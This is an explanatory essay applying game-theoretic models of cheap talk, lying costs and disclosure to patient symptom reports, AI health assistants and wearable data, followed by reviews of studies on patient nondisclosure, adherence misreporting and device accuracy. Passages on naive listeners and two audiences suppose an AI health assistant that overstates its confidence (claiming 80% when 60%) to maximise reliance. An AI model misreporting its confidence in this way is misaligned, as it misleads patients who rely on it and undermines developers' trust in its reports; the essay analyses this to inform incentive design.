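At 60% accuracy, patients whose own information points to the cheap treatment refuse the expensive one. The others already suspect they need the expensive treatment, so they keep accepting it even if the doctor recommends it more often. At 75%, too few patients wrongly suspect they need it for this to be profitable, so the doctor also has to persuade some of the sceptical patients, who tolerate much less overselling. A mediocre symptom checker could therefore leave its users worse off than none at all, while a good one would help them. Patients can't avoid this harm by promising to ignore what they have read, because once they have the information, using it is in their interest.

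### Making exaggeration expensive

Patients may feel bad about lying, an insurer may audit a claim, and forging a record takes work. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds such costs to the Crawford–Sobel model. In its main example, a sender in state *t* who claims to be in state *m* bears a cost of *k*(*m* − *t*)², so a higher *k* makes lying more costly. If the cost comes from random audits with fines proportional to the square of the exaggeration, *k* is the chance of an audit multiplied by the scale of the fine, so halving the chance and doubling the fines leaves *k* unchanged.

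Suppose the pain report again has a bias of 0.1, and *k* is 0.25. A patient without pain who claimed the worst pain imaginable would then lose 0.25 by lying, as much as from a treatment that missed the patient's ideal by half the scale. Kartik's formulas give the following equilibrium.

| True pain | Pain the patient claims | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
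| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 |

Almost everyone exaggerates, yet the doctor works out the exact pain of every patient below 0.62. Patients can't simply stop exaggerating, because a doctor who expects inflated claims would take an honest 0.30 to mean 0.09. Kartik compares this to students who take a degree only to prove their ability, since patients bear the cost of lying without fooling anyone. Patients in more pain have to claim more than those in less, and above 0.62 they run out of higher claims to make. Kartik proves that this happens however high the cost of lying is, as long as the scale has a top and a patient with the highest possible pain does best by reporting it truthfully.

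The doctor's expected loss falls from 0.031 under cheap talk to 0.0045, so the reports remove 95% of the uncertainty instead of 63%. Patients' expected loss also falls, from 0.041 to 0.033, even after including the cost of lying. This cost also allows reports to be informative at larger biases. With *k* at 0.25, they carry some information until the bias reaches 0.5, twice the limit for cheap talk.

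The doctor can also let the patient choose the treatment. The doctor's loss is then only the square of the bias, here 0.01. Wouter Dessein showed in 2002 that in this version of the model, whenever cheap talk can convey anything, the doctor does better by letting the patient decide than by relying on cheap talk. With a high enough cost of lying, asking the patient is better than letting the patient decide. According to Kartik's numerical analysis, a *k* of 0.25 is enough at every level of bias.

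These results depend on a lying cost that grows with the size of the lie. A two-hour wait burdens honest and dishonest patients equally, so it isn't a lying cost. As the lying cost *k* shrinks towards zero, the equilibrium approaches a cheap-talk partition in which everyone claims to be at the top of the scale. A training penalty for claims that a later check finds false could act as a lying cost for an AI health assistant, but only for claims that somebody can check.

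### Proof, and what silence implies

At the other extreme from cheap talk, the sender can't lie but can keep quiet. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this case in 1981. Suppose an insurer rewards active customers, and every customer has a tamper-proof activity score that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Customers choose whether to show their score, and all want the insurer to think it is high.

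1. If nobody showed a score, the insurer would assume 0.5 for everyone. Customers above 0.5 would do better by showing theirs.
2. The silent customers would then all be below 0.5, and the insurer would assume 0.25 for them. Customers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now show theirs.
3. The argument repeats until only a customer with a score of zero has no reason to show it.

Economists call this *unravelling*. The insurer learns every score without demanding any, because it assumes that anyone who stays silent has the worst possible score. It also assumes the worst that a vague statement allows. In Kartik's extension of his model to withheld information, a sender who says only that the state lies within some range gets the response for the bottom of that range.

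Unravelling requires that every sender can prove the truth and that the receiver knows this. If three in ten customers have no watch, a customer who shows no score may not have one. Customers with a watch who scored below about 0.35 can then stay silent too, and the insurer, unable to tell the two groups apart, assumes about 0.35 for everyone who is silent. This benefits customers with low scores but harms those without a watch, whose true average is 0.5. Unravelling also requires that the receiver knows whether the sender wants to seem healthier or sicker. A patient who withholds a sleep record may be hiding good sleep from a benefits office or bad sleep from an employer.

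Kartik's extended model connects the two extremes. When the bias is so large that every sender wants to appear at the top of the scale, reports convey no information if there is little to deter lying, and full information if the deterrent is prohibitive. How hard a report is to falsify can therefore matter more than how much the sender wants to falsify it.

### Listeners who take claims at face value

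Some patients will believe an assistant that says it is 80% sure. *Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) adds such listeners to the model. A share *α* of receivers do exactly what the message suggests, while the rest allow for the sender's bias. The sender can't tell which kind is listening.

The sender overstates by *b*/*α*, which is more than its bias *b*, because receivers who allow for exaggeration give it a reason to exaggerate more. It exaggerates no further because naive receivers would then go too far even for the sender. With a bias of 0.1 and half the receivers naive (*α* = 0.5), an assistant whose answer has a 60% chance of being right says 80%. Naive patients rely on the answer too much, even by the assistant's standards, while the others subtract 20 points and arrive at the correct 60%.

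Naive receivers thus have the same effect as a lying cost and lead to an equilibrium of the same shape. In the example, strategic patients learn an answer's exact reliability if it is below 76%, but every answer above that comes with a claim of 100%.

This has an awkward consequence for public education. The next table compares losses in the same example after a campaign reduces the naive share.

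| Share of naive receivers | Overstatement | Exact information up to | Loss of a naive receiver | Loss of a strategic receiver | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| 30% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.087 | 0.004 | 0.029 |

People who learn to discount the claims gain a great deal, but the exaggeration gets worse for those who stay naive, and the average loss rises. Ottaviani and Squintani conclude that reducing the sender's bias is safer than teaching people to expect it.

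Their result describes one equilibrium among several. They also show that the outcomes of the ordinary partition equilibria survive if the share of naive receivers is small enough. But those equilibria require strategic receivers to hold a strange belief, that a sender who makes an unexpectedly low claim meant something higher. The inflated equilibrium also requires the sender to adjust its exaggeration to the audience, which a real assistant would do only if it had learned to in training.

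### Ranking instead of rating

An assistant whose objective is always to maximize reliance on it can't credibly rate its own answer, but it may still be able to say credibly that it is less sure of the dose than of the diagnosis. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, showed that experts can credibly rank several issues under fairly simple conditions. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010), in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, extended the idea to experts however large their bias.

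Suppose the reliabilities of the diagnosis and the dose are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The assistant wants the patient to rely on both as much as possible. If it says the diagnosis is more reliable, the patient's estimates become 2/3 for the diagnosis and 1/3 for the dose. If it says the reverse, the estimates swap. The total is 1 either way, so the assistant gains nothing by lying. The ranking removes a third of the patient's uncertainty about each part, whereas a rating of either part alone would remove none.

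The method also works when the sender cares more about one issue than the other. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example, a news network covers two political scandals and gains four times as much from exaggerating the first. The audience knows this, so it raises its estimate only slightly when the network plays up the first scandal, but a lot when the network plays up the second. With the right dividing line between the two messages, the network gains equally from either one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a line always exists if there are at least two issues and the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth.

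Even if a patient wants as much treatment as possible for everything, a doctor can believe them about whether their back or their knee hurts more. Asking patients to rank their complaints may therefore tell the doctor more than asking them to score each one.

The receiver learns little about overall levels from a ranking, though. An assistant that is surer of the diagnosis than of the dose may be unreliable on both. If the sender gives each of *N* issues a fixed weight, it can credibly reveal almost everything except the weighted total it cares about, provided the receiver knows the weights. If the sender is more eager to hide an unreliable dose when the dose is dangerous, its preferences depend on the truth and the guarantee no longer holds. However, Chakraborty and Harbaugh find that small departures of this kind do little damage.

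### One report, two readers

A developer may read the same statement of confidence that the patient sees. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study how honesty changes when one message reaches two receivers. Their model has two states, and each receiver chooses between two actions. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each receiver, so incentives to lie to one can cancel incentives to be honest with the other.

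In the invented example below, the assistant does better by telling the truth when the number is positive and by lying when it is negative. Patients always rely more on an answer that the assistant presents as reliable, but the developer rewards the assistant for admitting that an answer is unreliable.

| Who receives the statement | Answer is reliable | Answer is unreliable | Is honesty an equilibrium? |
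|---|---|---|---|
| Patient only | +2 | −2 | No |
| Developer only, large reward for admissions | +1 | +3 | Yes |
| Patient and that developer together | +3 | +1 | Yes |
| Developer only, small reward for admissions | +1 | +1 | Yes |
| Patient and that developer together | +3 | −1 | No |

When the reward is large, the developer's presence makes the assistant honest with the patient as well, which Farrell and Gibbons call *one-sided discipline*. When the reward is small, the patient's presence causes *subversion*: the developer can no longer believe a report that would have been credible in private. A separate report that only the developer reads would avoid subversion, but it would leave the patient without credible information.

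Sometimes two receivers can believe a public statement from a sender whom neither could believe in private. This *mutual discipline* arises when the sender is tempted to exaggerate to one receiver and understate to the other. Suppose a patient sends the same letter to a benefits office, where worse symptoms bring more money, and to a licensing authority, where they may lead to the loss of a driving licence. In the basic model, a patient who gives the two offices equal weight acts as if there were a single bias, the average of the two. If the biases are 0.4 and −0.3, neither office could believe anything in a private letter. The shared letter has an effective bias of 0.05 and can credibly distinguish three levels of severity, which removes 81% of the uncertainty. *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) confirms for a general version of the Crawford–Sobel model that public messages can be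 informative where private ones can't. It also finds that a sender who can inform both receivers privately can always inform them publicly.

This last point doesn't carry over to claims that senders can prove. *Lobbying with two audiences* compares public and private proof and finds that mutual discipline disappears. Instead, a sender may reveal everything to each receiver in private but not in public. Letting everyone see a report is therefore a better remedy for cheap talk than for documents that the sender can choose to withhold.

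### Repeated reports and later checks

Many patients see the same doctor for years, and a developer can go back and check an assistant's old answers. If the receiver learns the truth after each report, it can threaten to stop listening to a sender who has lied. A sender who cares enough about the future would then be honest every time, and the receiver could use the information as it saw fit.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, point out that this threat is weak because both sides are worse off once the receiver stops listening, so both would like to forget the lie and start again. A sender who foresees this has little reason to fear being ignored. They therefore consider only equilibria in which the two sides would never both prefer to abandon a punishment. They prove that in these equilibria the receiver falls short of the ideal outcome by at least some fixed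 amount, however much both sides care about the future.

A receiver who already gets perfect results can't punish a liar without losing something too. A compromise solves this problem. In the pain example with a bias of 0.1, suppose the patient reports honestly at every visit and the doctor always adds 0.04 to the treatment the doctor thinks best. The doctor's expected loss is 0.0016 and the patient's is 0.0036. After a lie, the doctor stops adding the 0.04 for a while and gives the same treatment for any pain in the worst quarter of the scale. This raises the patient's loss to at least 0.0040, whatever the patient says, but lowers the doctor's to 0.0013, so the doctor is willing to carry out the punishment. A similar penalty, in which the patient becomes vague about mild pain, stops the doctor from breaking the agreement.

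Both sides do much better than with a single report, where their expected losses were 0.031 and 0.041. But to get honest reports, the doctor has to give slightly more treatment than seems right, and Kivinen and Kuzmics show that this excess grows with the patient's bias.

Their model assumes that the true state becomes known after each round and that the receiver has no other expert to turn to. A developer can find out whether an assistant's answer about a drug interaction was correct, but nobody can later check how much pain a patient felt last March. Repetition therefore doesn't keep pain reports honest in this way, though it may keep patients honest about whether they took their tablets.

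### Adding a number to a description

A form can ask patients to describe their pain freely, give a number based on a standard questionnaire, or do both. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, May 2026) studies reports based on an *anchor*, a reference value that only the sender sees. Here the anchor is the score the patient would get by answering the questionnaire without trying to influence anyone. It may differ from the true pain, since two people with the same pain can interpret the questions differently. Departing from the anchor has a cost for the patient, but the choice between words such as "mild" and "severe" is cheap talk.

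Bertomeu proves that when the interests of patient and doctor are very close, both do better with the patient's words alone than with words and a noisy number. Words can then distinguish many narrow grades of pain, and the number adds little within each grade. The number also makes the next grade up more attractive to patients near a boundary, so the grades must widen to remain credible. The harm is tiny, with an extra loss of about a hundredth of the total in his numerical example.

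At moderate divergence, both sides can do better with the combination than with either part alone. Bertomeu computes one such case, in which pain follows a bell curve and the bias is half a standard deviation, which would be about 0.14 on the scale used above. Words alone then distinguish only two grades, so the number can add much more. The result is not a general theorem. His analysis also assumes that the sender chooses the word before seeing the anchor, so a form based on it should ask for the description before the questionnaire.

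His more surprising result is that a number without words conveys more about pain when the penalty for departing from the anchor is weaker. Suppose pain and the noise in the anchor have the same spread. With the penalty set at 1, the number conveys 72% of the information about the pain, whatever the bias. At 0.1, it conveys 99%, because patients stretch their claims so far that the claims vary much more with pain than with the noise in the anchor. But they need an unlimited scale to do this. At a bias of half a standard deviation, the average claim under the lower penalty is about 4.5 standard deviations too high. A scale that stops at ten would bring back the crowding at the top that Kartik found.

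### Where a wearable reading fits

A reading from a watch can fit several of these models, depending on who controls it on its way to the receiver.

| How the reading travels | Model that fits | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The watch sends it straight to the doctor, and the wearer can't alter it | The doctor's own examination | The doctor depends less on the patient's words, and patients may have less influence over their treatment |
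| The wearer decides whether to share a genuine record | Provable disclosure | Silence counts against the wearer if the receiver knows that a record exists |
| The wearer can produce a false reading with some effort | Lying costs | Readings are inflated but informative, with crowding at the top |
| The wearer reads it privately and then reports a number | A private anchor | The effect depends on the bias and on what it costs to depart from the reading |

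The third row usually applies when money depends on the reading. Kartik offers falsified data as an alternative interpretation of his messages. Faking 2,000 steps requires moving the watch, and faking 10,000 by hand takes longer. If a machine moves it, the extra 8,000 steps take almost no effort, and the reading becomes nearly as easy to fake as a spoken claim. An insurer who pays by the step might therefore learn less from a high count than a doctor who pays nothing for it. Capping the payment at a modest daily target would at least remove the reason to fake steps above it.

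A genuine reading can also turn into cheap talk when software interprets it. The raw movement data may be hard to forge, but the "recovery score" a company calculates from them is a claim that neither patient nor doctor can check without knowing the formula.

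## Surveys and record checks of what patients report

Schottmüller's model predicts that patients will exaggerate to a doctor who weighs costs. Yet when researchers ask people what they have kept from their doctors, most of the answers are problems they concealed rather than exaggerated, such as unhealthy diets, skipped tablets and depression. Researchers can't check reports of pain, because no record exists of how severe it was. The evidence therefore comes mostly from facts that patients may admit later or that can be checked against another source, such as whether they took a medicine.

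### What patients admit to keeping back

Clinicians have a saying that they should double the alcohol a patient admits to and halve the exercise. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) mentions this rule and reports two online surveys that asked US adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. One survey recruited 2,011 people, with an average age of 36, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The other recruited 2,499 people aged 50 or over from a commercial survey panel.

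| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they | Mechanical Turk | Panel aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with a recommendation | 46% | 31% |
| Did not understand instructions | 32% | 24% |
| Had an unhealthy diet | 25% | 20% |
| Did not take a prescription as instructed | 23% | 18% |
| Did not exercise | 22% | 22% |
| Took a certain medicine | 15% | 10% |
| Took someone else's prescription medicine | 14% | 9% |
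| At least one of these | 81% | 61% |

Because the question asks about "ever" avoiding telling, one silence in a lifetime counts, which makes the totals sound worse than they are. But the percentages also include people who had nothing to hide. Someone who always takes tablets as prescribed can't conceal having skipped them, so among people who do skip them, the share who have kept quiet about it must be higher than the table shows. The question also covers only silence, and a patient who said "yes, every day" but took the tablets most days may or may not have thought of that as avoiding telling.

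The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured (82% in the Mechanical Turk sample and 64% in the older panel). Many didn't want to hear how harmful a habit was (76% and 61%) or felt embarrassed (61% and 50%). Others didn't want to take up the clinician's time (45% and 36%) or didn't think the matter was important (39% and 33%). In both samples, people who rated their health as worse were more likely to have withheld something.

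The same respondents also answered questions about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, count only those who had experienced at least one of the four, so people with nothing to disclose don't lower the rates. Of these, 48% in the first sample and 40% in the second had kept at least one from a clinician. For suicidal thoughts alone, the figures were 38% and 37%. Some of these people may have told a different clinician, or the same one later.

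Surveys can uncover motives that no log records, but they rely on people to be honest about their own lack of candour. Levy and colleagues expect that any dishonesty in the survey made the figures too low. The reasons respondents gave are less reliable than the figures, because respondents ticked them from a list, perhaps years after the appointment, and may have been justifying their silence rather than remembering what caused it.

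### Claims checked against a record

In *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries* (2003), people with chronic pain had to record their pain three times a day for 21 days. Some used an electronic diary that stamped each entry with the time. The others filled in paper cards kept in a binder that secretly logged when it was opened. Their cards showed entries within 15 minutes of the scheduled time for 90% of the scheduled entries, but the log showed that only 11% could have been made on time. On the 32% of days when nobody opened the binder, patients still handed in cards for more than 90% of the scheduled times. Patients with the electronic diary made 94% of their entries on time.

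Forgetting to make an entry doesn't explain why a card would carry a time when the binder was shut. A few patients may have thought the time on the card meant the time they were describing, but most probably wanted to look as though they had followed the instructions. We can't tell from the log whether the pain scores were wrong, since a patient who fills in Tuesday's card on Thursday may remember Tuesday quite well. The electronic diary had other features to encourage regular use, so the time stamp may not be the only reason for the 94%. Invivodata, one of the three institutions behind the study, supplied electronic diaries for clinical trials and had an interest in the result.

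Patients' reports of taking their medicines can also be checked against records. Of the 314 studies of medicine-taking in *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (2025), 72% used questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Multicomponent Digital Therapeutic Program on Inhaled Medication Adherence*, tested such a questionnaire alongside a device that recorded every use of an inhaler. Their 158 patients in Beijing had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition. All received the device, and 106 also got reminders, feedback and extra follow-up.

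| Weeks of the trial | Device only: patients reporting good adherence | Device only: median share of doses taken | With reminders: patients reporting good adherence | With reminders: median share of doses taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 79% | 77% | 87% | 85% |
| 4–12 | 80% | 31% | 83% | 74% |
| 12–24 | 73% | 12% | 73% | 43% |

By the last 12 weeks, the typical patient without reminders was taking about one dose in eight, but nearly as many patients as before reported good adherence. Researchers who relied on the questionnaire would have concluded that the reminders had no effect.

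One column gives a share of patients and the other a share of doses, so the difference between them is meaningless. The questionnaire also covered only the week before each clinic visit. Patients who resumed using their inhalers just before a visit could have answered honestly about that week and still given a false impression of the previous three months. Wu and colleagues think the gap is too large for this to explain all of it, and also blame poor memory and the wish to make a good impression. Deliberate lying is a less plausible explanation, because the patients knew that a device was counting their doses. During the trial, however, clinicians didn't review the counts of patients without reminders, so a false answer carried little immediate risk.

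Blood tests can reveal even larger gaps. PrEP (pre-exposure prophylaxis), a medicine people take to avoid catching HIV, leaves a trace in the blood. *Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis initiation, continuation and adherence among pregnant and postpartum women* (2025) describes a South African cohort in which 81% of 183 pregnant women reported taking the pills every day. Drug levels matched daily use in 7% of them, and a third had no detectable drug. But the researchers tested only women who had reported taking PrEP in the previous 30 days. Leaving out the 63 women who had not reported taking any, about one in six of the whole group, makes the group look less candid than it was.

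Doctors may not notice when patients overstate how reliably they take their medicine. Šilhán, Hýža and colleagues (2025), in *The use of combined remote electronic monitoring and blood concentrations of antipsychotics*, checked whether 55 outpatients with schizophrenia or a related disorder were taking their medicine. For a week, a pill dispenser logged each opening, and blood tests before and after showed whether the drug level had changed. By these criteria, 17 patients weren't taking their medicine reliably. Fourteen of the 17 estimated that they took at least 80% of their doses, and doctors rated 16 of the 17 as reliable.

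The patients' own estimates removed about 1% of the uncertainty about who was reliable, measured by *p*(1 − *p*) as for the tick box earlier. The doctors' ratings removed about the same amount. With 55 patients, neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

The criteria may be partly at fault. Only four of the 17 opened the dispenser too rarely. Nine of the other 13 counted as unreliable because their drug level had *risen* by more than 30%. Perhaps they had been skipping doses and stopped because they were being monitored. Smoking, diet and differences in metabolism can also shift drug levels. *Medication nonadherence* (2025) reports a consensus that no method is a gold standard for every purpose, and sensors also make errors.

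Even physical evidence such as a pill count can be easy to fake, because a patient can throw away a few tablets before an appointment. *Design, Characteristics, and Implementation of the Financial Support for Low-Income Patients* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, between 32% and 48% of patients who passed a pill count had drug levels that suggested poor adherence.

Other comparisons have found patients' reports much more accurate. Jere, Bidwell and colleagues (2026), in *High Concordance of Self-Reported and Objective Measures of Antihypertensive Use*, asked 233 people with high blood pressure in Malawi whether they were taking medicine for it. The answers matched medical records or medicine packaging for 224 of them and removed about three-quarters of the uncertainty. This was an easier question than how many doses someone had missed. The researchers had also asked participants to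 bring their records and medicines, so a false "yes" might have been discovered. Even a matching record or packet doesn't prove that someone took the tablets.

Patients' errors don't always make them look better. For 97 PrEP users in *Improving Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Adherence in People at Risk for HIV* (2026), self-reports and drug levels agreed only moderately, but the errors showed no significant bias towards overclaiming. *Longitudinal Course and Baseline Predictors of Trajectories of Clinician-assessed Adherence* (2025), a study of kidney transplant patients, cites evidence that self-ratings detect more missed medicine than other methods do.

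Forgetting explains some of the remaining errors. *Estimating Prevention-Effective Adherence to HIV Pre-exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)* cites an Australian trial with 89 participants in which unaided self-reports agreed with drug levels 76% of the time. Agreement rose to 96% when a clinician helped participants recall what they had taken. Forgetting is the simpler explanation for most of that improvement, because help with remembering does little to correct deliberate lies, though the clinician's questions may also have made a false account harder to keep up.

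### Experiments in which nobody gains by exaggerating

A record can show that a patient's report was wrong without showing why. Experiments can isolate a cause, though most of those below had people describe symptoms they didn't have.

In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to write simulated reports of an unusual headache and flu-like symptoms, and told them at random that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports. A language model scored how useful each report was for judging urgency, using measures that physicians had validated. Reports supposedly meant for the chatbot scored lower. According to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026), these reports averaged 229 characters, compared with 256 for the doctor, and the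 effect also appeared among participants who had such symptoms at the time.

The difference in length is about five words. Whether that matters depends on which words go missing.

Nobody in this experiment was competing for an appointment, so the bias was close to zero, and the basic model would allow a complete report. But the model leaves out the effort of writing. Someone who expects the reader to ignore details has no reason to type them, as in the babbling equilibrium. The University of Würzburg similarly suggests that people think an AI matches them to standard patterns and misses what is particular to them. It also mentions doubts about the AI's diagnostic skill and worries about privacy. Privacy would be a strategic motive, because it concerns who else may read the report. A comparison between two supposed readers can't separate these motives. The researchers suggest that developers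 show users examples of good descriptions and have the AI ask for missing details.

In an experiment published in February 2026, Adam Mahdi of the University of Oxford and his colleagues tested what people decide after consulting a chatbot about a medical problem. They gave almost 1,300 volunteers written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them either to consult one of three chatbots or to use whatever source they liked. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers entered the scenarios directly, the chatbots identified the condition 95% of the time and recommended the right action 56% of the time. Volunteers who consulted the chatbots named the condition less than 35% of the time and chose the right action about 44% of the time. Volunteers who used a search engine named the condition over 40% of the time.

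StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) points out that these volunteers were only playing patients. That limits how far the percentages apply to people who are ill and frightened, but it also rules out several explanations. The volunteers had no embarrassing secret to protect, were not trying to get a treatment, and had the symptoms in front of them in writing.

Two volunteers described the same kind of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and the model suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that could have been fatal. In the Crawford–Sobel model, the sender knows the state and chooses how much to reveal. The second volunteer knew the symptoms but probably didn't know that the sudden onset was the important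 part. Patients who are trying to be helpful can still leave out the decisive fact, and changing their incentives would not prevent this.

A GP who worked on the study writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbots often mentioned the right condition somewhere in the conversation, but participants didn't always notice or remember it. So the drop from 95% to 35% was not entirely due to what participants failed to report.

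The models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Llama 3) date from 2024. A newer assistant might ask whether the headache came on suddenly, and that one question would recover the missing fact. The GP writes that studies of newer models suggest the same problems remain, but gives no figures.

### Is understatement a bias in the other direction?

The theory also allows for patients who want less treatment than is best for them. If *b* is −0.1, the patient wants slightly less, and the earlier pain example is reversed. The boundary moves from 0.3 to 0.7, and the doctor responds with 0.35 to the lower message and 0.85 to the higher one. A report of severe symptoms is now more precise and more believable, while "it's not too bad" covers everything from no pain to quite a lot. A doctor who doubles the number of drinks a patient admits to is correcting for a negative bias.

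Some of the survey answers fit this well. Among people who had kept quiet about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault, Levy and colleagues found that avoiding a difficult next step was a reason in 62% of cases in one sample and 51% in the other. For suicidal thoughts, the survey's examples of such a step were taking antidepressants and seeing a therapist. A patient who hides suicidal thoughts to avoid seeing a therapist disagrees with the doctor about the right action, and *b* measures that disagreement.

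Wanting more or less treatment doesn't explain some other answers. Between a quarter and a third of respondents had concealed that they didn't understand a clinician's instructions, but misunderstanding a prescription doesn't help a patient get either. They seem to have wanted the clinician to think well of them. In the 2018 survey by Levy and colleagues, people withheld information so as not to seem stupid (38% and 31% of cases) or difficult (51% and 38%). Patients who claim to take more of their medicine than they do are a similar case, because a doctor who believes that a patient takes every tablet may respond to poor results with a higher dose or a stronger drug, which the patient probably doesn't want.

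The model could still explain the silence as strategic if it counted the doctor's good opinion as part of what the patient gains. Shame is harder to include, because some of it comes from saying the words, however kindly the doctor responds. Such shame penalizes telling the truth, the reverse of a lying cost, so the patient's report is no longer cheap talk. Letting patients write the answer on a form that the same doctor will read could help separate shame from fear of the doctor's reaction. Patients who fear the reaction would still hold back, but those who can't bring themselves to say the answer aloud might write it down. The chatbot experiment by Reis and colleagues can't settle this, since few people are ashamed of a headache or the flu.

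If the bias *b* can take either sign, some value of it will fit any report. The same patient could have a positive bias when overstating back pain and a negative bias when concealing how much they drink. Bias can reasonably differ between situations, but this explanation can be tested only if the stakes show which way a report should lean before anyone reads the report.

### Do reports change when more depends on them?

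None of these studies varied what patients stood to gain from a report, such as a disability payment, a controlled drug or a better place on a waiting list. The closest they come is a comparison of Levy and colleagues' two survey samples. The table gives the share of cases in which people chose each reason, with the Mechanical Turk sample first.

| Reason for keeping quiet | Diet, medicines and other everyday matters | Depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or assault |
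|---|---|---|
| Did not want a difficult change or next step | 32.7%, 35.2% | 62.4%, 51.1% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5%, 30.6% | 57.1%, 52.7% |
| Felt embarrassed | 60.9%, 49.9% | 72.7%, 70.9% |
| Did not want to be judged or lectured | 81.8%, 64.1% | 66.4%, 53.4% |

People mentioned treatment and records much more often when disclosure could lead to therapy or a lasting entry in their file, as expected if they decide strategically what to disclose. But embarrassment also rose, and an unhealthy diet differs from a sexual assault in so many ways that the comparison can't isolate the effect of those consequences.

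People may be more candid when they have little left to lose. In *A cross-sectional study evaluating the frequency of HIV drug resistance mutations* (2025), every participant had been diagnosed with HIV while in a PrEP programme. Of the 106 with little or no drug in their blood, 65 described their adherence as poor or only fair. Their admission rate looks high beside the South African women's claims of daily use, but that cohort's blood tests covered only women who had reported taking the pills. The diagnosis may also have changed how participants remembered the previous months.

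The triage patients whom Brenman and colleagues interviewed adapted their wording to get appointments, but that doesn't show how far their reports moved from the truth. A direct test would give people on a surgical waiting list the same pain questionnaire, telling a randomly chosen half that their score will help set their place in the queue and the other half that only researchers will see it. The two groups would be equally ill on average, so a higher average score in the first group would reveal exaggeration. Exaggeration alone would do doctors little harm, because if everybody added two points, doctors could subtract two. It is more important to compare how closely each group's scores track something harder to fake, such as how far patients can walk when they don't know that anyone is measuring. If the first group's scores track it less closely, the stakes have made the scores less informative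 to doctors.

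## Validation studies and tampering cases for wearable data

A watch could supply the kind of measure this test needs, because it counts steps without asking the patient anything. But the wearer and the maker each have several chances to change a reading before a doctor sees it.

### From skin to screen

*Wearable Technologies to Improve Physical Activity, Sedentary Breaks, Training, Sleep, and Safety* describes how wearables usually produce sleep data. Sensors record movement and detect the pulse from the light that the body absorbs and reflects. A phone app sends these recordings to the manufacturer's server, where proprietary algorithms convert them into hours of sleep and other scores.

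| Step | What happens | Who or what could distort it | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing | Someone puts the device on or leaves it off | The wearer, by choosing the days or lending the device | Anyone who sees the wearer |
| Sensing | Sensors record movement and light | The wearer, by shaking the device; a loose strap or a bumpy road | A laboratory with a reference instrument |
| Scoring | Software turns the signals into steps, sleep stages or calories | The maker | A laboratory can test the scores, but only the maker can inspect the method |
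| Editing | The wearer corrects entries or types in new ones | The wearer | The service, if it keeps the original and marks manual entries |
| Sharing | The wearer sends some or all of the record | The wearer | A receiver who gets the whole record straight from the service |

Scoring is the hardest step to check. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* reports that makers' algorithms lack transparency, which makes their strengths and limitations hard to understand. A laboratory can still compare the scores with a reference instrument, but its results hold only for the people and software it tested. The maker is also a sender, because it decides whether to display "6 h 12 min" or "about six hours", and the wearer can't tell from the screen how much of the figure is guesswork.

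*Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* describes a study in which 162 adults received an Apple Watch with the researchers' own step-counting app, which could alter the count it displayed. The researchers recruited people with little experience of trackers, who wouldn't know how many steps they usually took.

### Accuracy against reference instruments

Random error scatters readings on both sides of the truth, while systematic bias pushes them in one direction. *The accuracy of VO2 max, heart rate and energy expenditure measurements* (Lambe, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's Pixel Watch 3 with laboratory tests of 34 people. The watch's estimates of VO₂max, the most oxygen a person can use during exercise, were only 0.53 mL/kg/min too low on average, but estimates for individuals missed by much more in both directions. Such a watch might be accurate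 enough to compare two large groups, but not to judge one patient's fitness. Averaging a month of that patient's readings may not fix this, because an error that looks random across people can be the same for one person every day.

The broadest recent evidence is *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers* (Hogue, Khoury and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 47 studies but excludes sleep. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) compared five devices with an electrocardiogram over 536 nights, but in only 13 people. *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* reviews tests of the Oura ring against polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves and other signals.

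| Measurement | Error in recent devices | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate during sleep | 1.7% for an Oura ring, 2.7% for a Polar watch | Dial and colleagues |
| Heart rate during exercise | Below 5% for an Apple Watch on a treadmill | Hogue and colleagues |
| Steps in steady walking | Commonly below 5% | Hogue and colleagues |
| Asleep or awake | Misses about 6% of sleep and 26% of wakefulness | *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* |
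| Stage of sleep | Wrong about 47% of the time | *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* |
| Energy use | 10–40% | Hogue and colleagues |

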